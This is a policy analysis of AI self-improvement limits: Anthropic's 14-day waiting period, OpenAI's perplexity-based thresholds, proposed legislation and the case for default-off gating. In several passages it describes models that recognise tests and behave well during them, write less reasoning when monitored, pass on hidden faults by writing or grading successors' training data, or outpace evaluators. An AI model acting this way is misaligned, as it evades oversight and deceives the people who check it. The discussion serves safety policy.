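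## Anthropic's waiting period and the proposals for shared limits

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced on 30 November 2026, governs when a finished model can start helping to build the next one, which OpenAI's rules do not specifically cover. It bars a new model that advances the frontier from research meant to make future models more capable, but exempts safety and security research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the model can do this exempt research during the 14 days once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

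In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He announced the 14-day rule in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a possible law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the passage on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats this as a wide range of activities, from models writing code for filtering data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor doing the same. He thinks AI can't do the latter yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

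The waiting period is his attempt at a middle course between those extremes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop and give people time to study each model before it helps build another. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable frontier models, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

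### How much a wait slows the loop

Suppose a developer needs c days to build each generation of model, and each new model must then wait w days before it can work on the next. The number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (c + w)

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
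| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait removes about one in seven generations if each would otherwise take 90 days, and two thirds of them if each would take seven. Even if a developer could build a new model instantly, a 14-day wait would limit it to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. The rule is a sensible speed limit because it slows development only slightly at today's pace and much more if the loop speeds up.

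In practice, older models keep working during the wait, but the formula assumes that work on the next generation can't start until the newest model is available. Suppose the newest model could do the research for its successor in 80 days, and the model before it works four fifths as fast. During a 14-day wait, the older model does work that would have taken the newer one 11.2 days. The newer model then needs another 68.8 days to finish, so the successor arrives after 82.8 days, a delay of 2.8 days rather than 14.

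The time lost in this example is

w × (1 − speed of the older model / speed of the newer model)

so a wait costs more when each model is a big improvement on the last. If the newer model worked twice as fast, the loss would be seven days. Very short generations behave differently. If the newer model could do the research in seven days, the older one could do it in 8.75 and finish before the wait was over. The developer would have its next model without using the previous one at all, and the generation would have taken 8.75 days instead of the 21 that the formula gives.

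Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect with a much fuller model of AI progress. He assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In his median forecast, full automation of AI research arrives about two months later than it otherwise would, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. Lifland is highly uncertain about the estimates for the longer wait, and the forecasts depend on his assumptions about how AI research speeds up. But they are consistent with the simple arithmetic, in which the delay is modest while older models remain nearly as useful as the new one.

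He calls the 60-to-90-day period a good first step but wants a longer one. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic may also lengthen its own waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei defends the 14-day wait on the grounds that it at least stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Lifland agrees that 14 days has some value, partly as practice.

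Lifland's assumption about incremental improvements is generous to the proposal, because Amodei's legal version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might never trigger the wait if it released ten small updates instead of one large one, even though the tenth model would be as capable as the large update. The law could guard against this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The FDA's guidance for medical devices similarly uses a fixed earlier version as the baseline.

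### What happens on the fifteenth day

Unlike a default-off gate, a waiting period ends whether or not anyone has used it to check the model. If Anthropic's researchers were too busy to look for problems in a new model during the 14 days, the rule would still allow the model to be used for research on the fifteenth day.

A fixed waiting period has an advantage over evidence because a model can't influence how quickly time passes, whereas a model that recognises tests may behave well during them and so pass a gate it should have failed. An auditor can also check a date far more easily than an argument about alignment. Waiting periods and evidence work best together. For example, the shop could refuse to let a new assistant grade transcripts for two weeks, and continue to refuse until staff had compared its gradings with their own.

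Amodei's legal version partly addresses this, because the agency could extend the wait if it disliked what it learned. But if the agency did nothing, the model could be used in research once the wait ended. This matters if agencies are slow, as Amodei says political institutions are in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An agency that needed four months to decide would do so after a 90-day wait had ended. If the law instead kept the model out of research until the agency had received and accepted a report, a slow agency would delay the developer, who would then have a reason to send good evidence early.

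Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to the exemption for safety work because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The exemption is also harder to defend because much research is both. For example, a better way to stop a model from cheating on its coding tasks would make it more honest and probably a better programmer.

The exemption also lets new models do some of the most sensitive work. A new model that had picked up a hidden fault in training could do lasting damage when helping to align its successor, for instance by writing the examples meant to teach good behaviour or by grading the results. Anthropic's condition that it must first confirm the model is safe for internal use reduces this risk, and is the part of the rule that most resembles a gate. The case for the exemption is that the newest model may be the best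 at finding security holes and faults in other models. A narrower exemption could keep most of that benefit by letting the new model search for faults but not write or grade anything that a later model will train on.

### The delayed pretraining run

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. This delay is closer to a default-off training gate than the 14-day rule is, because the run depends on a judgement about readiness as well as a date. Anthropic has not said what evidence would satisfy it.

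During the waiting period, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. It now requires its most sensitive training and inference to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its training environments and pretraining data. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

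Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because small-scale research at Anthropic continued, and ideas found in November can go into a run that starts in January. The delay can still be worthwhile if its purpose was to protect the weights from theft, because a company can't recover weights that somebody has copied.

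Outsiders cannot directly check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. It does cite indirect evidence from the 26 October filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm the dates, and The Straits Times reports that METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices.

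### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised more than a delay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would hold it back until better ones existed. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to define each level by the time it reached the one below.

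Anthropic changed its promises as its models improved. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the release of Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, the first model to need the third level of protection. The original 2023 policy required Anthropic to have defined the fourth level in detail by then, including the tests that would give early warning of it. The policy in force had general thresholds for that level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

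Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this condition is that if one company pauses work on a dangerous model, an equally capable but less careful rival may release the same kind of model slightly later. But the condition lets Anthropic continue development in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

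The remaining thresholds also leave room for interpretation. Anthropic's policy sets one at "dramatic acceleration", which is harder to check than a number would be. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR interprets METR's evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and thinks the company seems to have crossed this threshold already.

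The waiting period is much less demanding for Anthropic than the old pledge was, but it does not depend on what rivals do. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two models on 9 November but has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that each week a company holds back, a competitor can win over its customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company would prefer a slower race, none wants to slow down first. Shared limits are an attempt to solve that problem.

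### A limit set by prediction

A waiting period limits how fast models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on how far models may improve before better safeguards exist. He proposed this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and suggested perplexity as a measure of improvement.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

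log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Worse predictions give higher scores. Pretraining lowers this number, so researchers also call it the training loss.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the values OpenAI published. The last column converts them into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

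| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from progress on this one measure. He doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. The best argument for his proposal is that a fall in perplexity can indicate a stronger model before anyone knows what it can do, whereas ordinary capability tests cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. Developers can also track the loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed an agreed limit.

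The proposal has another advantage over limits on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who notes that much of the speed-up from AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer could build a much stronger model by improving its methods, without exceeding a limit on computing power, but the measure would show any resulting drop in perplexity.

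### What the number leaves out

Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. The first is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. OpenAI's figures come from held-out parts of its own internal code. Keeping that code private helps prevent models from training on the test, but it also stops rivals from repeating the measurement.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points to a further difficulty. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.67, so the second appears to have passed through all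 of Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the developers would still need to agree on a passage.

The second weakness he identifies is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

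The third, and the most serious for a gate, is that perplexity measures pretraining and misses improvements made afterwards. Reasoning in writing before answering makes a model far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. The same would be true of many improvements to a harness. Perplexity would not have reflected the Mendel Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot, for example. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and continue to improve the model in other ways. Pachocki does propose using other measurements alongside perplexity, and a gate would have to rely heavily on them to detect these improvements.

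Lastly, some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Limits at equal intervals on the scale would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability between reviews.

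### What would let developers past the limit

Pachocki would keep the limit in place until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve, and there are already signs of this. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it.

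This proposal ties the limit to a milestone, so it is a gate rather than a delay, and waiting alone would not satisfy it. But nobody could apply the gate yet. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki has also not named a first limit or a date.

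OpenAI endorsed the general idea in a statement on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay was published. It proposed a series of capability thresholds and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI also proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

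OpenAI would apply those limits even to perfectly aligned AI, arguing that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. This goes further than most safety cases, which try to show that a model will behave as intended. Under this principle, good evidence of alignment would not by itself justify an unlimited increase in intelligence.

Lifland doubts that capability thresholds are the right tool at present. Given the current science of risk assessment, he expects disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. He would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but an inspector can count chips without having to decide whether a model is honest. Its weakness, as the METR researcher described, is that developers can learn to do more with the same chips.

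If competing companies agree on any of these limits, their promise to develop products more slowly can also look like an agreement to restrict output, which American competition law generally forbids. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such deals raise significant issues under the Sherman Act and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Anthropic can avoid this problem by adopting a waiting period alone. A shared perplexity limit would be much safer for the companies if Congress authorised it or made it law.

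### Putting the limits into law

Amodei's outline for a law contains four other principles besides the waiting period:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
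- Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Existing laws require less before training starts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and to evaluate and reduce the models' most serious risks. Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on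 published safety plans and incident reports. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before it begins a training run or lets a model help build its successor.

Requiring companies to write reports can also produce reports of little value. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and work from another. He supports Amodei's principles on risk assessment and testing but doesn't see how to write them in a way that prevents an unwilling company from complying only on paper. Independent auditors would help, but only with the kind of access that Mowshowitz found missing from OpenAI's agreements with its assessors.

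Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI rule. Under that rule, a company that let a dangerous model into its research on day 91 could not defend itself merely by showing that the waiting period had ended.

Congress has passed little AI regulation so far, and Republicans have mostly followed President Trump in opposing it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House might still resist one.

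Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A permanent ban avoids having to decide what evidence is enough to proceed, because no evidence would lift the ban. It would still need a test for superintelligence, and somebody would have to apply that test before the system existed.

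Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that companies can build it safely. To separate these reasons, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, they disagree about whether such a deal is possible. If he would not, his case rests on the claim that companies can build the technology safely, which Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain.

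### Regulators, incumbents and China

By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but none on controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep out new competitors.

The worry about officials applies to some of the principles more than others. Officials need a great deal of discretion to block a model because its risk is "unacceptable", but very little to enforce a fixed waiting period, since they only have to determine whether the model is covered and when its training ended. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects many problems with giving the government this power, but considers it better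 than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They would still cover a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would find the cost of audits harder to bear than Anthropic would. The waiting period is fairer to competitors because it has the greatest effect on the company whose new model is furthest ahead of its old one, and followers can use the time to catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest two relevant tests for any such policy: it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that others can easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A mandatory wait does well on the first test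 because it removes the advantage a company gains by skipping the wait.

A follower could also be in China, beyond the reach of American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and from methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on research methods or computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

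A rough calculation from Lifland's estimates, assuming that Chinese developers lose no time, suggests that a two-month delay to the full automation of AI research would use up about a third of a lead of six or seven months. A delay of three and a half to five months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work would use up between half and four fifths of it. The United States could therefore probably adopt a 60-to-90-day wait by itself and keep its lead, but not a wait several times as long. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead, so he wants an early pause in AI research to allow time to negotiate an agreement with China.

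## Should the burden of proof lie on switching the loop on?

Under a gate, a mandatory wait or a ban, a developer needs a reason to go ahead and needs no reason to stop. The general argument for this default has four premises:

1. Some of the harm a self-improving system could do is irreversible.
2. An error in one version can pass into later versions.
3. The loop may outrun its evaluators, or make them worse.
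4. Evidence is cheaper to gather before people depend on the system.

The argument also assumes that leaving the loop off is tolerable in the meantime, and critics mostly attack that assumption.

### How well the premises hold up

Some harms, such as the theft of model weights, are irreversible, but developers can easily undo many changes to a prompt or to a coding agent in a sandbox. Irreversibility therefore supports strict gates on changes that could do lasting damage and much lighter ones on the rest.

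Later versions inherit good changes as well as bad ones, so inheritance alone does not favour caution. But the loop does not select against faults that leave the score unchanged or raise it, as deleting a safeguard can. Such faults can also spread quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If the earliest had a hidden fault and helped to train the other two, Anthropic could have had three faulty models by the autumn without releasing any of them.

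In September, Amodei warned that unchecked recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If models start to improve twice as fast, a three-month review will span what used to be six months of progress. Tests also become less informative as models improve. The forum user wunan quotes a complaint that, according to one Anthropic system card, all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

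Evaluators can use AI too, so they can keep up if it speeds up evaluation as much as it speeds up everything else. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because the clearest gains so far are on tasks with answers that a program can check, and judging whether a model is honest isn't one of them.

The harm from dependence is easier to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the increase to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If so, taking AI away from Anthropic's researchers would cut their pace from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of 40 per cent. Taking it away when it contributed little would have slowed them only slightly.

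OpenAI's dependence also seems to be growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's statement that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Some evidence can only come later, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But a developer can measure how well its staff work without AI only while they still sometimes work that way.

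### The decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to switch on a self-improving system that has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Switching it on is worth 1 if it is safe and −100 if it is unsafe, and leaving it off is worth 0. The developer can also run a test, which subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, and switch the system on only if it passes. The test wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe systems.

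| Choice | From safe systems | From unsafe systems | Cost of the test | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch it on untested | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × −100 = −5 | 0 | −4.05 |
| Use a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.05 × 0.1 × −100 = −0.5 | −0.1 | about +0.26 |
| Use a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.05 × 0.2 × −100 = −1 | −0.1 | about −0.25 |

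Switching the system on makes sense only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. After a pass on the better test, the chance is 0.6 per cent, so it is worth going ahead. After a pass on the weaker test, it is about 1.2 per cent, and the developer is better off keeping the system off. The weaker test would therefore not be worth using even if it were free.

With these payoffs, the test has to catch about 85 per cent of unsafe systems to be worth using. If a model sometimes detects the test and behaves well, a test thought to catch 90 per cent could fall below that threshold without anybody noticing.

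Whether the better test is worth using also depends on the starting risk. It is worth using when the chance that the system is unsafe is between about 0.2 and 7 per cent. If the risk is lower, the developer might as well skip the test, and if it is higher, a pass is not reassuring enough. Default-off is therefore a poor rule for changes that are very unlikely to do harm.

All these numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the developer knows them. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how likely a new frontier model is to be unsafe, and nobody knows how many unsafe models a given test would catch. The example also covers only one decision. If a loop promoted 50 versions in a row, each with an independent 0.6 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 25 per cent.

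### The cost of leaving it off

The most questionable number in the example is the zero for staying off. If AI research would lead to a cure for a disease, people will die of it during the delay, and their deaths are as irreversible as any accident. Delay can also slow safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its waiting period. A developer that keeps its best model switched off may learn more slowly how to make the next one safe.

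Suppose that leaving the system off has a value of −5. Switching it on untested is now better than leaving it off, because its expected value is −4.05. Using the better test is better than both. The test rejects 14 per cent of all systems, and each rejection now has a value of −5, but its expected value falls only to about −0.45. Switching on untested would become the best choice only if leaving the system off had a value below about −31. When delay is harmful, that is usually a reason to make the test faster and more accurate rather than to skip it.

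Delay also has benefits of its own. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that workers may find it harder to adapt when technology changes quickly, and that laws and regulators may lag behind. These problems would arise even if every model behaved as its developer intended.

### Competition between labs

If only one lab adopts gates, it may lose its lead to a lab that does not. The less careful company then produces the dangerous model anyway, and the careful one has less influence over what happens next. Few labs have much of a lead. According to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, Anthropic estimates that even its Chinese competitors are only six to 12 months behind.

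METR's estimates give a rough idea of how far a gate would set a lab back. If a lab that worked at twice its old pace stopped using AI in research for three months, it would make 3.6 months of progress at the old rate, while a similar rival that kept using AI would make six. The lab would be about five weeks behind when it resumed. A gate on only the newest model, such as Anthropic's waiting period, would set it back less. A lab with a lead of a few months could absorb one such delay, but not one for every generation of models.

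A lab that holds back alone can still reduce the risk. If two labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of switching on an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 per cent. If one lab keeps its system off, this falls to 5 per cent. The reduction is smaller if both systems are likely to share the same flaw, and the benefit may disappear if the rival responds by cutting its own tests. Skipping a gate can also delay a lab. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 led to weeks of pauses, and it abandoned a model it had already invested in.

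The competition objection is weakest against gates that barely slow a lab down, such as keeping the evaluator out of the model's reach, which a lab can adopt whatever its rivals do. It is much stronger against a gate that could stop a lab for months, where a rule that applies to every lab is the better answer. So far, agreement in principle has not been enough. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. In October, a month after Amodei's call, Anthropic itself was still improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

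Competition also affects what outsiders can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version of its assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this by saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This concern is reasonable, and it applies to any rule that requires public evidence. Confidential inspection avoids the problem, but then everyone else has to trust the inspector. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would let more people see the evidence without giving the details to competitors.

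### Evidence that exists only on paper

Once a company needs a document to proceed, its staff will learn to produce one, and a long report can look convincing without supporting its conclusion.

Anthropic's risk reports give this objection some support. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, with questions framed in a way that weakened the results. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News, METR also said the public report understated how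 much Anthropic was accelerating.

Both reports had weaknesses, but outsiders found them because Anthropic had written its argument down and let METR check it. Without the requirement, a weak argument could have gone unwritten and unchecked. The objection does mean that a gate provides very little protection if it checks only whether a report exists. It is therefore a good reason to involve people who can run their own tests, see the underlying data and publish an unfavourable conclusion, but it does not show that going ahead with no stated argument would be safer.

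### If no evidence could be enough

Some people think gating is insufficient. Mowshowitz expects that full recursive self-improvement, if it came soon, would probably kill everyone, and argues that nobody should be allowed to build it. On this view, a system more capable than its evaluators can learn to pass any test they write, and nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

The decision example shows why a larger possible loss makes sufficient evidence so hard to provide. If an unsafe system caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the test would have to catch about 99.85 per cent of unsafe systems to be worthwhile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test is that good, a developer would have to run it on about 2,000 unsafe systems and catch every one, but no developer has that many dangerous frontier models to test.

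Researchers could skip some of those trials if they understood how a model works, much as engineers can calculate a bridge's strength without testing many bridges to collapse. They do not yet understand large language models well enough to do this. A loop that builds successors with no people involved would therefore stay off today under either a default-off rule or a ban.

Unlike a permanent ban, a gate could open if the science improved. This is an advantage only if the standard stays fixed while the evidence gets better. Under commercial pressure, a company may lower the standard instead, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A ban is harder to weaken quietly, but it would be a poor rule to apply to all self-improving systems, since it would treat a shop's nightly fine-tuning like a model that designs its own successor.

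### How strong the loop already is

A last objection is that gates are premature, because AI still only helps people do research. They would slow useful work now to prevent a process that may never start. Whether this is right depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the available measures define that in very different ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Result in 2026 |
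|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | How fast Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks after October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | The share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | How productive they are with the newest internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times |
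| Calculation by Cunningham and colleagues | How much research effort rises with each extra point of model capability | About 9%, with 15% needed for the loop to sustain its own acceleration |

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

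The result depends on which models METR counts. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The estimate may be too high if progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, or if benchmarks exaggerate how much models improve at messier work.

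If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone has made research about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. That is just short of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 9 November Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, although this was uncertain. A day later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that the company had met it. The statements can both be true because Anthropic based the one in the filing on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

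The 26 per cent figure in the Automation Index comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures who leads the work, so it does not convert directly into speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with the other 74 per cent. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from such help, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

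The staff's figure of 12 is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. A company speeds up less than its individual researchers do, because they also wait for experiments to finish. If they did half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on self-reports.

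Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what this implies for research, and others at METR disagree with his model. One difficulty is that the extra code may be worth less than the code engineers would have written anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calculation, it happens if

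return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is estimated at 6.5, using the Epoch index. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

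Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by taking the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff had earlier attributed to Claude and spreading it over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025. They get about 9 per cent per point, and they think the fourfold figure was already too high. So AI could have doubled the pace of research without the acceleration being self-sustaining.

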